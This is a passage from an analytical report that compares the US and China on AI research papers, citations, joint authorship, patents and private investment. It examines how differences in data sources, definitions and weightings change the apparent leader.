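| Growth in yearly output, 2019 to 2024 | 119% | 35% |
| Average citations per article | 22.3 | 33.9 |
| Highly cited articles | 59,577 | 43,026 |
| Share of all highly cited articles | 33% | 24% |

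China had 76% more articles than the United States but only 38% more highly cited ones. About 13% of Chinese articles were highly cited, compared with 16% of American ones. Multiplying each country's articles by its average citations gives about 10.3 million citations for China and 8.9 million for the United States, a Chinese lead of 16%. India is third in articles, with 186,797, but fourth in citations, behind the United Kingdom. Its output is growing faster than China's.

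An earlier edition of the Almanac showed the United States ahead of China in highly cited AI research. ETO reported that 25% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had Chinese authors and 18% had American authors. Among highly cited articles, the American share was 36% and the Chinese share was 31%.

The fall in the American share of highly cited articles from 36% to 24% is too large to be entirely real, and a change in method probably explains much of it. Both periods include 2019 to 2022. If the American share in those years was still about 36%, and 2023 and 2024 supplied as much as half of the highly cited articles in the new period, the share in those two years would have to be only 12% to bring the average down to 24%. In October 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory changed the corpus's sources and the software that matches authors to institutions, which could have lowered the American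 share for the older years too. China leads in the current data, but it's impossible to tell from the two editions when it took the lead.

The gap also depends on the subfield. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, China has 19% of articles on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, and the United States has 18%. Each country has about 26% of the highly cited articles. In medical uses of AI, a large field with nearly 200,000 articles in six years, the United States leads with 21% of articles to China's 15%.

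Nine of the ten organizations with the most AI articles are Chinese universities and institutes, and the tenth is France's national research center. Among the ten with the most highly cited articles, six are Chinese and three are American (Stanford, MIT and Harvard). But of the ten companies that publish the most, six are American and four are Chinese, with Microsoft first at 4,641 articles.

### Why another study finds a wider gap

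Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* also puts China ahead in highly cited AI research, but by a much wider margin. Its figures come from OECD.ai, the AI statistics site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which takes them from OpenAlex.

Hung and the Almanac roughly agree on China's share of the world's AI papers. Hung's yearly figures for China from 2020 to 2024 average about 27%, close to the Almanac's 25%. For 2025, Hung gives China 35.9% and the United States 12.0%, but that is a single year with incomplete data.

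In the Almanac, the American share of highly cited articles is well above the American share of all articles, but in Hung's data for 2025, the American share of high-impact papers (13% to 14%) is slightly below the American share of all papers (15% to 16%). China has about 48% of the high-impact papers and 38% of all papers. These percentages are shares of a combined total for 11 countries and the European Union, so they are higher than shares of the world total would be.

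The two sources define almost everything differently:

| | Research Almanac | Hung |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | Articles that CSET's classifiers label as AI | Papers that OpenAlex tags as AI or machine learning, so a computer vision paper needs one of those tags too |
| Joint papers | Full credit to each country | Credit divided among the authors' countries |
| Highly cited | Top 10% of the publication year | Top 25%, by citations per year since publication |

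Using the top 25% instead of the top 10% tends to pull a country's share toward its share of all papers. That could hide some of the American advantage but is unlikely to turn it into a disadvantage. Dividing joint papers lowers the American share further, since a larger part of the best-cited American work is done jointly with China.

Missing data may matter more, since OpenAlex has authors' affiliations for only about 51% of AI papers. Hung also suggests that as American researchers move from universities to companies, less of their work reaches OpenAlex.

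Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* analyzed OpenAlex data using rules closer to the Almanac's, counting the top 10% of papers by citations and giving each country full credit for joint papers. China was still ahead by 2022, so its lead does not depend on Hung's wider threshold or on dividing credit for joint papers.

Hung's average citation figures for 2025, about 38 per Chinese paper and about 15 per American paper, are harder to accept. Hung downloaded the data in early 2026, when many of those papers were only months old, yet Chinese papers in the Almanac average 22.3 citations after several years. Until someone explains the figure of 38, it is weak evidence that the average Chinese paper is now cited more than the average American one.

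### How many of China's citations come from China

Citation totals include citations from a country's own researchers, and for China these are a large share. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) cites a Japanese government institute's finding that 62% of citations to China's most-cited papers came from within China, compared with 24% for the United States. Both figures cover all of science, not just AI.

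China leads in total citations in the Almanac's AI data, but if the same percentages applied to all of those citations, about 3.9 million of China's would come from abroad, compared with 6.7 million of the American ones.

But leaving out home citations penalizes a country for having many researchers. When a Chinese author cites an American paper, the citation counts toward the American foreign total, but when that author cites a Chinese paper, it doesn't count toward China's. Deng and colleagues also point to earlier research showing that every country tends to cite American papers more than expected.

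The researchers tried to separate national preference from size, using more than 44 million papers in Web of Science. They shuffled the citation links between papers at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and the years involved, the same. This gave them the share of home citations each country would get if nationality made no difference, and they divided the real share by this expected share. If random citing would give a country 30% of its citations from home and the real figure is 60%, the ratio is 2.

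China's ratio was above 1, so Chinese papers get more home citations than chance would produce. But the ratio was fairly low among the five countries in the study, and it has been falling. Deng and colleagues conclude that much of China's high home citation rate comes from the size of its output.

Part of that fall comes from how the ratio is calculated. A home share can't exceed 100%, so a country with an expected share of 5% could have a ratio as high as 20, while one with an expected share of 50% can't go above 2. As China publishes more, its expected share rises and its maximum ratio falls, regardless of whom its researchers prefer to cite. The study also assigns each paper only to its first author's country and has no separate results for AI. It gives good reason not to dismiss China's citations as self-promotion, but it can't show how much influence Chinese AI papers have abroad.

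### Joint research

Chinese and American researchers published more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, the most for any pair of countries, according to ETO data reported in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*. Britain and Australia ranked second and third among China's partners, far behind the United States.

This is partly because the two countries publish the most papers, so they would have many joint ones even if their researchers had no special interest in working together.

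The National took the total as evidence that research partnerships "continue to thrive", but a ten-year sum can't show whether the yearly number is rising or falling. The page is dated June 30, 2026, but the figure is older, since the article describes the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's R1 model as that week's news.

CSET's yearly figures are more useful for this question, although they are even older. They show that AI papers written jointly by Chinese and American authors rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021, while their joint papers in all fields fell by 5%. One year's change is too little to establish a trend. Readers can check what has happened since in the tracker's cross-border table, leaving out the most recent two years because they may be incomplete.

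The same table can be used for other countries. CSET used it to show that Singapore's joint AI papers with China rose by 120% from 2016 to 2021. That is a large change for a government trying to keep good relations with both powers, and a comparison of only the United States and China would not show it.

### Patents

The tracker's patent series stops at 2021, but WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* has more recent figures for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It reports more than 43,000 Chinese patent families published in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined. The United States was second. WIPO sorts inventions by where the inventor is, so its result doesn't depend on the tracker's use of the first filing as a proxy.

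*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers AI as a whole and finds that China had passed the United States in AI patents per year. The researchers trained a language model on hand-labelled patents, then used it to identify AI patents among those granted in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and in China from 2010 to 2023. They report 97% precision and 91% recall for the model.

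Their counts are not interchangeable with the tracker's, because they include only granted patents and sort them by the country that granted them rather than by where the inventor first filed. Their definition of AI also seems much broader. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the study, says that AI makes up 20% to 21% of all patents in both countries. The American office grants roughly 300,000 patents a year, so about 60,000 of them would be AI patents, while CSET's whole collection has a little over 360,000 inventions.

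Some analysts think China's patent count overstates its strength. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, notes that fewer than 10% of Chinese patent applications are also filed abroad. Most Chinese patents have therefore passed only China's own review and give no protection in other markets. Filing abroad costs money, so owners tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable there. But a company that sells only in China has little reason to pay for an American patent, however good its invention. The tracker's cross-filing table lets users compare the inventions that owners also filed abroad.

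The United States also leads in patent citations. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 shows that China has 74.2% of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. If both figures cover the same patents, the average American patent gets almost three times as many citations as the average Chinese one, if not more. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese inventors cite American work far more than American inventors cite Chinese work.

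Stock market valuations are the main evidence against dismissing China's AI patents. Fang and colleagues found that investors value AI patents more highly than other patents in both China and the United States, and Stanford SCCEI says this holds even for patents from Chinese state-owned companies and universities. If most Chinese AI patents were filed only to meet a target, investors would have little reason to pay extra for them. But the finding compares AI patents with other patents in the same country, so it doesn't show that a Chinese AI patent is worth as much as an American one.

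Chinese patents may also be closer to basic research. *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* (Ostertag, 2026) describes a study by Josh Lerner and colleagues that found this for several technologies. Universities filed 27% of the Chinese patents in that study and 3.3% of the American ones, which probably explains some of the result. University patents are more likely to build on recent papers, but they don't necessarily lead to products.

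American companies may also choose not to patent. WIPO says OpenAI appears to rely mainly on trade secrets and speed, with patents in a supporting role. A patent count reflects almost nothing of what a company achieves this way.

### Investment

The American lead in private investment is much larger than China's lead in papers. CIW gives the figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2025 as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The tracker's totals would differ from these even for the same year, because they also include acquisitions.

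The real gap in spending is almost certainly smaller. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford's own warning that private investment data probably understate China's spending, because the government uses guidance funds and other state vehicles that private databases miss. The tracker has a similar problem. Even so, the missing state money would have to exceed $270 billion in one year to close the gap.

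### How others reuse the figures

Many people see CSET's figures outside the tracker, sometimes without the warnings. Our World in Data now includes most of these warnings. Its 2026 page on publications mentions the missing Chinese research and the full credit each country gets for a joint paper. Its investment chart, previously titled "private investment in artificial intelligence", is now titled "External funding for privately held AI companies", which is harder to mistake for a country's total spending on AI.

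Our World in Data interprets the patent figures differently from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. The Observatory treats the country where a patent is first filed as a sign of where the inventor or owner is, so a high Chinese count means that China produces many inventions. Our World in Data treats it as a sign of where inventors expect to develop, make or sell the invention, so a high count could also mean that they see China as an important market.

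Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool took paper, citation and patent counts from CSET and weighted them, with other indicators, into a ranking of countries. The weights can decide who wins. The example below uses the Almanac's papers and citations and Stanford's investment figures, and gives the leading country 1 point on each measure and the other country a proportional score:

| | China | United States |
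|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Citations | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Private investment | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Score with 40% for papers, 40% for citations, 20% for investment | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The United States ranks above China when research, patents and investment are weighted equally, but below it when investment counts for less. Both weightings are defensible, and the final ranking alone does not show that the order depends on which one is used.

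Stanford may no longer use CSET's patent counts. According to Voronoi, a website for data charts, the patent figures in the 2025 AI Index came from PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's database. CSET also uses PATSTAT, but Stanford apparently went to it directly. The Vibrancy Tool's ranking for 2023 had Britain third, while a Voronoi chart of the tool's results has India third, behind the United States and China. Changes in sources or weights, as well as real changes, could move a country up or down, so rankings from different editions are not a reliable way to follow a country over time.

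The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, has used the data in scorecards of technological competition between the United States and China. A scorecard names a leader in each category but shows little of the difference between a large lead and one that a few journals missing from the data could reverse.

CSET's primer on patents warned that some advances in AI never become patents. Voronoi's version of this warning gives only part of the reason, that AI patents "relate to mathematical relationships and algorithms", which the law considers abstract ideas. A reader would not learn from this that patent counts miss part of the research.
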